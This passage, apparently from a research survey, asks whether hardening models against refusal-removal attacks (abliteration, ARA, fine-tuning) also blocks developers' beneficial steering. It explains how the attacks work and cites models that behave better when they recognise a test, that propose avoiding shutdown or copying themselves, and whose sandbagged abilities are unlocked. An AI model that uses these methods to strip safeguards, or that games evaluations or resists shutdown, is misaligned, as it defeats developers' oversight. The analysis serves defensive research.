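The benchmarks test models that researchers hardened themselves, whereas *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) tests ordinary releases. It compares an older and a newer model in each of five pairs from the Qwen, Gemma, OLMo and Mistral families. The developer of a new attack, arbitrary-rank ablation (ARA), had claimed that removing directions works well on older models but increasingly fails on recent ones. ARA optimises changes to the weights rather than estimating a refusal direction. These changes are meant to make the model's internal outputs on harmful prompts resemble those on harmless ones, while keeping the outputs on harmless prompts the same.

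Young gave every method 100 search trials and the same limit on how much it could change the model's first-token predictions. An automatic judge counted refusals on 972 harmful prompts. After attacks that remove directions, the newer models' refusal rates ranged from 1 percentage point below their predecessors' to 37 points above. After ARA, they ranged from 26 points below to 34 points above.

Of these differences, only the increase for OLMo after direction-based attacks was clearly larger than the variation between repeated runs. The increase for Gemma came from a set of prompts about malicious code, and the newer Gemma was easier to attack on the public test sets. On the newer Gemma and OLMo models, ARA lost less of its effectiveness than the other attacks did, as its developer's claim would predict, but it lost more on one of the Qwen pairs. Each ARA result comes from a single run, and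 some verdicts changed when Young varied how much change to the model was allowed.

There is no general trend towards models that resist abliteration. Where a newer model did resist, the cause is unknown. Young mentions three possible causes, but didn't measure any of them: safety training that spreads refusal over more directions, changes in architecture, and later layers that compensate for the edit. The search was also limited to 100 trials, so an attacker with more time might remove refusals that survived it.

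ARA could be a serious problem for defences that hide or distort the refusal direction, because it works without measuring one. It is now the default method in Heretic. Brugere and colleagues tested INSEP against a version of Heretic that searches over directions, so INSEP's good results there don't show how well it would resist ARA.

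## Does resistance to attackers also weaken developers' own steering?

Published tests of hardened models mostly measure attack success, over-refusal and general ability. They leave out whether developers can still steer the model. If training makes a model ignore changes to its activations regardless of who makes them, developers lose several tools they already use.

### What developers use steering for

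Someone who hosts a model can add the refusal direction while it runs, so that it refuses even when a jailbreak prompt would otherwise have worked. Adding the same vector to every activation also makes the model refuse harmless requests. Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, avoid this by computing a different vector for each activation:

h → h + λΔh

Here λ sets the strength, and Δ is a matrix that should map harmless activations to roughly zero and malicious ones to the refusal direction r. To find Δ, Sheng and colleagues collect activations on many harmless prompts and identify the null space, the directions along which those activations have almost no component. They restrict Δ to act only on the part of an activation that lies in the null space, then fit it by least squares to map activations on malicious prompts to r.

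Suppose harmless prompts produce the activations (1, 0) and (2, 0) and a malicious one produces (1, 2). Only the second entry is zero for all the harmless prompts, so Δ's output can depend only on that entry. To output r = (0, 3) for the malicious prompt, Δ multiplies the second entry by 1.5. With λ = 1, the malicious activation moves to (1, 5) and the harmless ones don't change. Sheng and colleagues report that AlphaSteer made models refuse jailbreak prompts more reliably than earlier steering methods did, while largely preserving their general ability. In a hardened model, AlphaSteer would work only if adding r still caused refusal and malicious prompts still differed from harmless ones in the null space.

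Developers, like attackers, sometimes steer models away from refusal. *Steering Externalities* (2026) describes a compliance vector that reduced a model's refusals of harmless requests but also made the model easier to jailbreak, even for attackers who couldn't see or change the steering. A defence that blocked all steering away from refusal would therefore also block this legitimate but risky use.

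Steering can also control character traits. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* found that when fine-tuning had made models malicious, sycophantic or prone to making things up, steering against the trait reversed the change but also made the models less intelligent. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that steering restored traits such as honesty after a malicious system prompt had suppressed them, without making the text less coherent.

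A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use, so safety testers also use steering to make it act as it would in deployment. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, Hua and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write Python type hints, a harmless coding habit, mainly when it seemed to be under evaluation. Steering with a vector built from the original model, before this training, made it behave during evaluation as it did in deployment.

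Anthropic has used this technique on its own models before release. *Tim Hua's Shortform* reports that Anthropic's researchers found Claude Sonnet 4.5 became more aware of evaluations over the course of post-training. Steering reduced how often it mentioned being tested, and sometimes made its answers more misaligned. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 covers steered versions of several tests, including behavioural audits and evaluations of deception and sycophancy. The main result, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, was that steering modestly increased cooperation with misuse and harmful system prompts and had little effect elsewhere. The card suggests that the model may be more willing to assist misuse in real deployment than ordinary tests indicate, or that thinking about whether it is being tested may just be part of how it recognises misuse. Such tests are probably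 becoming more necessary, since Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model mentions being evaluated significantly more often than earlier models did.

Hardening could make this kind of test misleading. If the steering no longer reduced the model's awareness of being tested, the model would behave the same with and without the vector. Testers might then conclude that this awareness did not affect its behaviour, when in fact they had failed to change the awareness.

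Interpretability researchers face a similar problem when they alter activations to find out which parts of a model cause a behaviour. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama-3.3-70B sometimes abandons an off-topic answer and starts again. When they set 26 features from a sparse autoencoder to zero, successful restarts fell from 3.8% to 2.8% of answers. When they zeroed comparable random features instead, the rate was 4.2%, which suggests that the chosen features help cause the restarts. If a model compensated for the change, the same experiment might show no difference, and the researchers could wrongly conclude that the features are irrelevant.

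### The argument for a conflict

A model's later layers have no input except the activations passed to them. If a developer and an attacker produce exactly the same activations, the rest of the computation is also the same, so no training can make the model resist the attacker but not the developer. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that resistance to steering may interfere with beneficial interventions as well as adversarial ones, because the model can't distinguish between them.

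But developers and attackers rarely make exactly the same change. They usually differ in the direction they add, its sign or the prompts they use. An exact match is most likely when a developer removes refusal to find out what an attacker could get from the model. Resistance isn't a loss in that case, because the developer wants to know whether the attack works. For other uses, any loss depends on how far resistance to attacks extends to different changes.

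The linear example gives a first answer. In it, the model refuses when a score is positive, and training can either raise the refusal margin or cut the sensitivity. We now add a jailbreak prompt that scores −2 in every version and that a developer wants the model to refuse. The last two rows of the table give the length a steering vector must exceed if it points in the most effective direction.

| | Original | Margin raised | Sensitivity cut |
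|---|---|---|---|
| Score on the harmful prompt | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| Largest change from a vector of length 1 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Length needed to stop the refusal | 0.80 | 1.40 | 1.33 |
| Length needed to make the model refuse the jailbreak | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.67 |

Training that raises the margin and training that cuts the sensitivity make the attack harder by about the same amount. Raising the margin doesn't make it any harder for the developer to steer towards refusal, but cutting the sensitivity means the developer needs a steering vector two-thirds longer.

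Whether training makes it harder to steer away from refusal depends on which prompts' scores it raises. If a harmless request has a score of 1, the original model wrongly refuses it, and a vector longer than 0.2 corrects the mistake. Training that raises only the scores of harmful prompts leaves this unchanged. If training raises every score by 3, the developer needs a vector longer than 0.8, and the model also refuses more harmless requests without steering. Over-refusal may therefore be a sign that correcting refusals by steering has become harder.

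A developer can use a longer vector, but longer vectors eventually make the output incoherent. If the text stays coherent up to a length of 0.5, the developer can make the original model refuse the jailbreak, which requires a length of 0.40, but not the model with reduced sensitivity, which requires 0.67.

If training made the model less sensitive to every change by the same factor, the text would stay coherent up to a vector length of 0.83, so the developer could use the longer vector, but so could an attacker. In the original model, the length needed to stop the refusal is 1.6 times the length at which the text breaks down (0.8/0.5), and the ratio is still 1.6 after the uniform cut (1.33/0.83). Reducing sensitivity therefore protects an open-weight model only if sensitivity falls more in the directions an attacker would use than it does in general. A developer who steers along those same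 directions then loses as much as the attacker does, unless the network responds differently to a push in the opposite direction.

### What LAT and circuit breakers encourage

Nobody seems to have compared the defences on this point, but their training objectives suggest some predictions.

The linear example suggests that LAT with larger perturbations encourages lower sensitivity. Raising the margin by 1 improves the score under the worst perturbation by 1, while cutting the sensitivity by 1 improves it by ε, the largest perturbation allowed. However, targeted LAT only pushes the model towards harmful answers, so it doesn't reward the model for ignoring a push towards refusal. Unlike a linear model, a real network can respond more strongly in one direction than the other, so steering towards refusal should remain more effective after targeted LAT than steering away from it. A developer may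 even be able to estimate a better vector, since Abbas and colleagues found that the LAT model's refusal direction was the most effective one to ablate in all three of their models.

Untargeted LAT seems more likely to interfere with steering in general, because its search isn't limited to perturbations that produce harmful answers. When the training examples are ordinary text, as in some of Casper and colleagues' experiments, the model learns to give its usual answer despite many different changes to its activations. Developers steer a model to change its usual answer, so this training might weaken their control of tone or honesty as well as refusal. If trainers perturb only harmful prompts, the effect should be narrower.

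RR doesn't perturb activations during training, so it doesn't directly reward the model for ignoring such changes. A vector that adjusts the tone of a harmless answer should work much as before, as long as the steered activation stays close to those the retain loss preserved. Steering towards refusal on a harmful prompt is less certain to work, because it adds the vector to an activation that RR may have moved and lengthened.

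RR would cause more trouble for researchers who steer a model towards bad behaviour to study it. If the steering vector produced states like those in the circuit-breaker set, the model would write nonsense instead of showing what the original model would have done. Zou and colleagues' Cygnet shows that circuit breakers can coexist with other ways of controlling activations, but we can't tell from its published results how well an arbitrary steering vector works.

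Training a model with its refusal direction ablated may reduce its sensitivity to steering more directly. A model could learn to refuse under DeepRefusal's training by no longer relying on that direction, and adding the direction would then also have little effect. ReFAT doesn't ablate the direction on harmless prompts, so developers may still be able to steer the model by adding it there.

### Hiding the direction, and why separation matters

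A method that hides the refusal direction can weaken steering without making the model any less sensitive, because the developer's estimate now points the wrong way. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, give some reason to expect this. They looked for a property of activations that predicts how well a difference-of-means vector will steer an ordinary model, and the best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio:

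SNR = ‖μ‖² / (total variance of the positive examples + total variance of the negative examples)

Here μ is the difference between the two groups' average activations. INSEP's separability score is similar but uses only the variance along the refusal direction.

Bhattarai and Alhanai tested six models on 38 multiple-choice datasets about personality, truthfulness and safety. They defined steerability as the slope of the line relating the model's preference for the target answer to the strength of the vector. The correlation between this slope and the signal-to-noise ratio was 0.76 overall and between 0.69 and 0.82 within individual models. It stayed at 0.74 after they controlled for differences between datasets or between layers.

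To find out why, they built artificial activations, each a multiple of a known concept direction plus a random mixture of a few other directions. The signal-to-noise ratio correlated strongly (0.91) with how closely the estimated vector matched the known direction. It correlated only weakly with the number of other directions in the mixture, and almost not at all with how much the directions overlapped. Poor separation may therefore accompany poor steering because it leads to a bad estimate of the direction, even if the model would respond well to a good one.

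INSEP is designed to reduce separation along the refusal direction. If Bhattarai and Alhanai's result holds for INSEP, a refusal vector estimated from the hardened model should steer it poorly. AlphaSteer would also be affected because it computes r from a difference of means, although its matrix Δ might still distinguish malicious prompts from harmless ones. Steering vectors for unrelated traits, such as honesty, should be less affected because INSEP doesn't target the separation between honest and dishonest answers.

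But the study compared concepts in ordinary models and didn't train any model to separate them less. Bhattarai and Alhanai acknowledge that a third factor might cause both good separation and good steering. They also tested only one way of constructing vectors and didn't check whether the steered models still wrote fluently.

A developer who found the right vector by another method might still steer such a model. In the earlier example of hidden refusal, harmful prompts gave (2, 3) and (−1, −3), harmless ones gave (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and the model refused when the second entry was far from zero. Adding (0, 3) makes it refuse both harmless prompts. No single added vector stops it refusing both harmful prompts, because the second entry has to fall for one and rise for the other. In this small example, the defence therefore makes it harder to steer the model away from refusal but still allows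 steering towards it. An attacker could still ablate the second entry. It's unknown whether real INSEP models share this asymmetry.

DDO leaves the refusal signal in place, so a steering vector estimated before the defence was applied might still work. But adding it would also trigger the decoys, whose effect on the answer depends on the training. AMRA replaces the signal with random aliases, so the old vector is less likely to work at the protected layers.

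### When an ordinary model resists steering

Some models resist steering without any of these defences, which McKenzie and colleagues call endogenous steering resistance. They asked five models from the Llama-3 and Gemma-2 families to explain 38 topics, from mathematics to housekeeping. During each answer, they added the vector for an unrelated concept to the model's activations at every token it generated. They set the vector's strength so that first attempts averaged 30 out of 100 for relevance. Another language model then looked for explicit restarts, such as "wait, that's not right", and scored each attempt.

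In one case, the vector represented body positions and the question was about probability. Llama-3.3-70B began to write about standing, sitting and lying, then wrote that it had made a mistake and gave a better explanation. The first attempt scored 0 and the second 75, although the second still included an irrelevant law of optics.

Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of about 4,900 steered answers and improved on its first attempt in 3.8%. The other four models improved in less than 1%. No restarts occurred in 7,892 answers without steering. The effect didn't depend on vectors from a sparse autoencoder, since difference-based vectors built from Wikipedia text gave a rate of 3.6%.

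A short instruction telling the 70B model to stop and return to the topic if it drifted raised its restart rate to 31.7% and its successful recovery rate to 14.8%. About half the restarts succeeded with or without the instruction, so the instruction mainly made the model restart more often. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that a prompt might also suppress the resistance when a developer wants steering to work.

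Fine-tuning gave a similar result. McKenzie and colleagues trained the smaller Llama-3.1-8B on answers that start off topic, admit the mistake and then correct it, and calculated the loss only on the correction. Under steering, the trained model attempted more corrections, but the share that succeeded didn't change. The training included no steering, so the model could learn the wording of a correction without learning to overcome a perturbation. They propose training under steering next. LAT already trains under perturbations, though for different goals.

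The model may be reacting to its own text. When McKenzie and colleagues gave the off-topic opening to an unsteered copy, it restarted 7.0% to 13.5% of the time, versus 2% to 3% for the steered model in the matching test. About 95% of the unsteered copy's corrections succeeded, compared with only about half of the steered model's. So a model can restart without detecting anything unusual in its activations.

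The improvement after the restart is harder to explain. The steered model's continuations scored 8.7 for relevance with no opening text, 30.4 after an ordinary on-topic passage, and 54.5 after the model's own correction. On-topic text therefore accounts for about half the improvement. The wording of the correction might account for the rest, or some internal mechanism might help the model resist the steering.

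This is limited evidence that developers' steering will fail. The model recovered in fewer than one in 25 cases, and those cases involved strong vectors for irrelevant concepts. A developer adjusting tone or honesty would usually produce text that still answers the question, so a restart would be less likely. But the researchers counted only corrections the model put into words, so they would have missed any silent ones. They also say nobody has yet tested the effect with safety-relevant steering, such as towards harmful content or honesty.

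### When a model learns to detect steering

If a model could recognise steering, it might learn to resist it. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) fine-tuned seven models to report whether someone had injected a concept vector and what the concept was. The best model detected 95.5% of injections for concepts that weren't in the training data and named the right concept 71.2% of the time. None of the models reported an injection when there hadn't been one.

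The researchers then steered five of the models towards particular wrong answers to factual questions. The table shows the percentage success rate, averaged over six steering strengths.

| Model | Before detection training | After detection training |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 14.1 | 39.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 21.2 | 34.8 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 33.0 | 45.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 33.0 | 42.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 24.2 | 28.6 |

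Steering worked better on every model after the training. This is partly because steerability counts only coherent output, and strong vectors often made the original models incoherent. At the highest strength, 55% of the original Qwen 2.5 32B's answers were incoherent. The trained versions stayed fluent and gave the wrong answer that the vector was meant to produce.

The training also damaged the models in other ways. The detection-trained Qwen 2.5 32B complied with 23% of harmful requests without steering, up from 1% before the training. Under a compliance vector, its rate was 32 to 36 points higher than the original model's. About 22 of those points were already present without the vector, so the full gap overstates how much the training changed the model's response to steering. Gemma 2 9B's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 82.8% to 13.0%.

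Fonseca Rivera and Africa found that in Gemma, the changes caused by different injected concepts rotate over later layers towards a shared direction that produces the report. Nothing in this process cancels the injected vector's effect on the rest of the answer. They think resistance would require training a model to answer correctly despite the perturbation, as LAT does. The results of detection training therefore don't show how LAT affects steering, although they do show that fine-tuning alone can change steerability considerably.

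### The missing measurement

No published work appears to measure benign steering on a model hardened with LAT, RR or a method that protects the refusal direction. The closest test is in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026), which presents a different defence for reasoning models. The paper estimates a direction associated with the defence, adds it to the undefended model on jailbreaks and harmless prompts, and subtracts it from the hardened model to try to undo the protection. It doesn't add a useful vector to the hardened model, so it doesn't show what developers lose.

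An experiment to fill this gap could use the versions of Llama-3 8B that Zou and colleagues and Sheshadri and colleagues released, since both started from the same chat model:

1. Take the original model, the two hardened models and a copy fine-tuned on the same kind of data without perturbations or rerouting. The copy would show how much of any difference comes from fine-tuning alone.
2. Choose vectors for several purposes: towards refusal on jailbreaks, away from refusal on harmless requests, against an unrelated trait such as sycophancy, and against awareness of being evaluated.
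3. Estimate each vector once in the original model and again in each hardened one, and try both.
4. Apply them at a range of strengths in both directions, on prompts that none of the models saw in training.
5. Measure the change in behaviour and the coherence of the text at every strength, and compare the largest change each model allows before coherence falls below a fixed level.

RR lengthens activations on harmful text, so a steering vector of fixed length could look weak for that reason alone. *Steerable by Design* (2026) tested how well attackers could counteract steering in models whose activation lengths differed by a factor of more than 500, so it set the strength as a multiple of each model's typical activation length. For RR models, the experiment should report both absolute and relative strength, because the typical length depends on whether the text is harmful.

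Testing both the old and new estimates of each vector would help separate the possible causes of any loss of steering. If the old vector failed and the new one worked, training would have moved the direction without making the model harder to steer. Hua and colleagues' vector still worked after further training, and *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* suggests the same for honesty, but neither involved training designed to resist changes to the activations. If both vectors failed, the model might have become less sensitive to steering, or the new estimate might be bad, as it probably would be with INSEP. A gradient search for a better vector could help show which explanation is right.

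Measuring the effect at different steering strengths would also help distinguish a higher refusal margin from lower sensitivity. If the margin were higher, developers would need stronger steering to stop a refusal, but each further increase in strength would have the usual effect. If sensitivity were lower, each increase would have less effect, possibly in one direction only. If steering also became less effective for sycophancy and evaluation awareness, the training would have made the model harder to steer in general, and developers would have to weigh that against the protection it gives.

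## Can a model resist attackers' interventions but accept its developers'?

The same change to an activation has the same effect on a model's later layers whoever makes it, so selective resistance has to rely on some other difference between developers and attackers. They may have different access to the model or want different changes, or the developer may hold a secret that the attacker lacks. Hoscilowicz (2026), in *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, distinguishes authorised steerability, which is how reliably builders can get the behaviour they intend, from unauthorised steerability, which is how easily attackers can get behaviour the builders disallow.

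### Keeping the activations out of reach

Hoscilowicz considers withholding the weights the only widely deployed way to keep a model easy for authorised people to steer and hard for anyone else. Users of a hosted model can't edit its activations, so the developer can leave it easy to steer. Resistance to activation perturbation then matters mainly if somebody steals the weights, although LAT and circuit breakers may still be worth using against jailbreak prompts.

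This separation is incomplete. Many hosted services let customers fine-tune the model, and *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites an experiment in which ten adversarial examples, costing less than $0.20, compromised the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that attackers may also use open-weight models to find weaknesses in similar closed ones. A developer can also apply an attacker's steering vector by accident, and a model that accepts its developer's steering would accept that vector too. *Steering for Safety, Hijacking for Profit* (2026) describes how people download ready-made vectors from public platforms, and how a malicious one could pass the user's checks while also serving its author's commercial interests.

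A developer who publishes a model could harden the released version and keep an unhardened copy for research. This is simple with RR or INSEP, because both train LoRA adapters that the developer can leave out of the private copy. The developer would need to merge the adapters into the public version's weights, because otherwise anyone could remove them.

However, research on the copy may not apply to the released model. Most knowledge and skills probably carry over, since good hardening barely changes benchmark scores, but anything closely related to refusal is less certain to. LAT changed how Llama-2 encodes refusal, and RR replaces harmful answers with gibberish, so a study of how the copy writes a harmful answer may describe a process that no longer occurs in the released model. Further training can also change how a model responds to steering, as it did in Fonseca Rivera and Africa's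 experiments. They don't rescale their steering vectors, which are differences between averages, so multiplying by the same α could push one copy harder than the other.

The problem is most serious for tests that steer a model to act as if it were deployed. Even if the unhardened copy behaves well under this steering, hardening could have changed the behaviour, and the developer can't repeat the test on a released model that resists steering. Comparing the two models without steering would help, but it can't reveal differences that appear only when the model no longer recognises the test. Restricted access is well established in practice, but there is only indirect evidence on how far research on an unhardened copy applies to the hardened model.

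### Resisting only the harmful changes

A developer could instead train the model to resist only perturbations that lead to particular harms. Targeted LAT partly does this, but it doesn't reward the model for still responding to useful steering. Sheshadri and colleagues' KL penalty covers only unperturbed harmless prompts. The developer could extend it by adding the same useful steering vector to the original and trained models and penalising any difference in their responses. The developer would then test vectors for traits not used in training to check whether the resistance had stayed narrow.

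Suppose the first entry of an activation controls refusal and the second controls tone, and a change of 1 in either entry moves the corresponding score by 5. A developer's tone vector is (−0.28, 0.96), which raises the tone score by 4.8 but also lowers the refusal score by 1.4. If training reduces the model's sensitivity to the first entry from 5 to 2, the tone score still rises by 4.8, but the refusal score falls by only about 0.6. Narrow hardening would reduce the side effect without changing the intended one. This assumes that training can change one sensitivity without the other, which the test on other traits would have to confirm.

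### Well-meant steering can weaken refusal

Such side effects are common in real models. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) steered six models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families towards or away from traits such as sycophancy, openness and self-awareness. They made 100 harmful requests, either plainly or with one of two simple jailbreak templates. On plain requests, steering usually changed the attack success rate by less than 15 percentage points. With the templates, some vectors raised it by up to 57 points and others lowered it by up to 50.

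The effect depended more on how the trait's vector lined up with the refusal direction than on what the trait meant. In five of the six models, the cosine similarity between the two correlated at −0.92 to −0.95 with the vector's effect on one of the templates. In Qwen 32B, a cosine lower by 0.1 was associated with 19 more points of attack success per unit of steering strength. The smallest model, Qwen 3B, showed no such relationship. When Li and colleagues removed the steering vectors' component along the refusal direction, the vectors affected attack success less, so the overlap is at least part of the cause.

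In *Steering Externalities*, even a vector that steers models to answer in JSON, a format that programs can read, made them easier to jailbreak. The vector raised the share of valid JSON from 61% to 74% in Llama-2 7B and from 69% to 81% in Gemma 7B. The proposed explanation is that both this vector and the compliance vector make a refusal less likely in the first few words of the answer, after which the model tends to continue as it began.

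A developer who checks only ordinary harmful requests could miss the problem. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, tried five ways of steering models to refuse fewer harmless requests. All five also used examples of harmful requests to preserve proper refusals. The table shows the percentage of answers to harmful requests that were safe, and the range of changes across the five methods in percentage points.

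| Model | Plain requests, unsteered | Change with steering | Jailbreak prompts, unsteered | Change with steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 97 | −10 to +1 | 55 | −30 to −19 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 88 | −3 to +5 | 60 | −18 to −5 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 95 | −8 to +1 | 92 | −15 to −8 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 92 | +4 | 60 | −16 to −10 |

Steering made little difference on plain requests in most cases, but on jailbreak prompts every method made every model less safe. Goyal and Daumé found that in Qwen's activations, harmful requests with a jailbreak prefix lay close to harmless requests, so a vector that encourages compliance with harmless requests also affects the jailbreak prompts.

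The developer's steering and the attack therefore overlap. When developers steer a model's tone or formatting, resistance to pushes away from refusal would keep them from weakening refusal by accident. But if they are steering to reduce over-refusal, the same resistance would block the effect they want, because on a disguised harmful request the correction and the attack are nearly the same change.

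### A separate channel for control

*Steerable by Design* takes a different approach called conditional pretraining, which gives the model a separate input for control signals from the start of its training. An ordinary language model has to infer from the text so far what kind of text it is continuing. If f is the kind of text, then

p(next word | text so far) = Σ p(next word | text so far, f) × p(f | text so far), summed over every f

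Whoever writes the text can influence the last factor. Suppose a word has a probability of 0.9 in a forum post and 0.1 in an encyclopedia article. If a few chatty sentences raise the probability that the text is a forum post from 0.2 to 0.9, the word's probability rises from 0.26 to 0.82. If the developer sets f directly to "encyclopedia", the word's probability stays at 0.1.

The training has four parts:

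1. Cut the training documents into segments and use a sparse autoencoder on another model to list the features in each segment. The larger of the two new models has 844 groups of features.
2. While the main network predicts a segment, give a second network some of the features that the segment contains and some that it lacks. The main network can read the second network's output, but the text can't alter it.
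3. Splice together segments from different documents, so that the earlier text is a worse guide to what comes next and the signals are more useful.
4. Train the model to predict the next segment's features too, so that it can supply its own signals when nobody steers it.

To steer the finished model, a developer replaces some or all of its own signals with those for the desired concept.

The tests steered models towards 50 concepts, then attacked them to make the concept disappear from the answer. In one attack, a language model repeatedly rewrote text added to the prompt. The new model, Mancelle-3B, kept 92% of its concept score under this attack, while Qwen2.5 3B, steered by an instruction in its prompt, kept 26%. The table gives the percentage kept under three other attacks. The first uses reinforcement learning to train a model to write the added text. The second uses a soft prompt, which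 consists of four optimised input vectors that needn't match real words. The third subtracts the concept's difference-of-means direction from the activations, at the most damaging strength that leaves the output at least 80% as fluent as before.

| Model and steering method | Trained attacker | Soft prompt | Subtracted direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mancelle-3B, control channel | 95 | 81 | 61 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, instruction in the prompt | 23 | 45 | 89 |
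| Qwen2.5 3B, steering vector | 62 | 67 | 35 |

The control channel resists attacks through the input much better than the other methods, but it has no clear advantage against an attacker with access to the activations. The researchers conclude that this access weakens the control channel about as much as it weakens ordinary steering. The steering vector's low score in the last column is unsurprising, because the attack subtracts almost the same direction the developer added.

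The channel also lacks access control, so anyone who runs an open-weight version can set its signals. The design therefore separates developers from people who write text for the model, but not from people who have its weights. The channel has to be present from pretraining, and preparing the signals for a full dataset without repetition would take about half as much compute as the pretraining itself. Mancelle-3B scored 35.0% on MMLU, compared with 38.6% for the most similar ordinary model. The concepts tested were topics such as rental services and mortgages, so the results don't show how well the channel would control refusal or honesty.

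### Steering that needs a key

A secret key could in principle distinguish the developer from everyone else who has the weights. The simplest version is a password in the prompt. *Identity Lock* (2025) trains a model to work only when the user includes certain wake words, and *Locket* (2025) lists several earlier systems that use passwords to control access to paid features. A developer might similarly train a model to accept steering only when the prompt contains a password.

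A password probably wouldn't stop someone who can edit activations. Later layers respond to the password only through its effect on the activations, and an attacker can search for an edit that has the same effect, just as Jermyn's Surgeon could flip a switch without factoring RSA-2048. The graft in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* unlocked abilities without the password.

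A key that changes the weights avoids this problem, because McKenzie and colleagues' argument that a model can't tell helpful interventions from hostile ones assumes that both parties run the same model. If the developer's key changes the later layers, identical activations can lead to different answers. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025) describes keys made up of the correct values for a small set of weights. The model is useless without those values, which protects the owner's property but rules out an open release.

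El Feghali, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks*, keep the public version usable. Their key specifies how to swap attention heads and MLP neurons between layers, which rearranges about 5% of the weights without changing their values. Pretraining updates these movable weights only through the rearranged model and the other weights through both arrangements, so the public model learns to depend on the weights that stay in place. The developers then train the movable weights on private material through the rearranged model, with a KL penalty to keep the public model's predictions the same.

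In one test, the rearranged model recalled all the facts in 400 invented biographies and the public model recalled none. Fine-tuning the public model on half of the biographies didn't recover any of the others, and a partial key was almost useless until it was more than 90% complete. But invented facts make the test easier to pass, because learning half of them doesn't help a model infer the rest, whereas an attacker might relearn a real skill from examples. The models had only 180 and 650 million parameters. El Feghali and colleagues didn't try attacks that analyse the activations, and didn't prove that the method is secure.

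These keys unlock knowledge and abilities. To make steering also require a key, developers would have to train the public arrangement to resist perturbation and the private one to respond to it. They might do better to make the dangerous knowledge itself available only with the key. The public model could then remain easy to steer, because an attacker who removed its refusals would find little dangerous knowledge.

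### Which should come first?

Casper (2025), in *Powering up AI Capability Evaluations with Model Tampering Attacks*, argues that resistance to tampering with weights or activations should be a core goal of safety research for both open and closed models. He notes that current models are very vulnerable to fine-tuning. The best defences withstand only dozens of fine-tuning examples, and a single training step on a large enough batch can sometimes undo key safeguards. He adds that fine-tuning brings out a hidden harmful ability at least as well as any other known method, even when the ability's trigger is unknown. If so, a model that withstands a short fine-tuning attack should also withstand prompts that nobody has thought of yet.

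His main evidence is that in 64 of 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks was more effective than the best of five prompt attacks. In a related experiment with 11 attacks, three underlying factors explained about 90% of the variation in how vulnerable the models were, so the attacks seem to exploit related weaknesses.

This is a good reason to test models by tampering with them, but a weaker reason to train them to resist tampering, because the pattern may not hold once developers train against the test. For example, TAR resisted fine-tuning best in Kuo and colleagues' comparison, but abliteration still usually defeated it. Casper's argument rests mostly on fine-tuning rather than activation perturbation, and he says LAT, which he helped develop, improved robustness less than he had hoped. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) also urges developers of open-weight models to invest in tamper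 resistance, but calls the available methods early-stage.

The case for keeping models easy to change is that developers need to correct them. Hoscilowicz describes a dilemma between safety, which requires that developers can easily steer a model to stop or refuse, and security, which requires that attackers can't easily steer it. Steering can also be a defence. *CounterSteer* (2026) uses it to stop models from following instructions hidden in the documents they read, and reports that they keep 93% to 100% of their usefulness on ordinary tasks. A model that resisted this steering would be more vulnerable to those hidden instructions.

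Developers have other ways to control a model, however. In Hoscilowicz's own experiment, Qwen3-30B proposed actions such as avoiding shutdown or copying itself 82% of the time, and changing a short instruction at the end of the prompt reduced this to 3%. Activation steering also isn't fully dependable, and *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) warns against relying on it for constraints on facts or identity. Losing activation steering would matter most where prompts are a poor substitute, as in tests of a model that recognises when it is being tested.

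The developer of a hosted model can get much of the benefit that Casper describes by tampering with a test copy, without making the deployed model harder to steer. The publisher of an open-weight model has more reason to put resistance first, because anyone who downloads the model can steer it and the publisher can't correct copies already downloaded.
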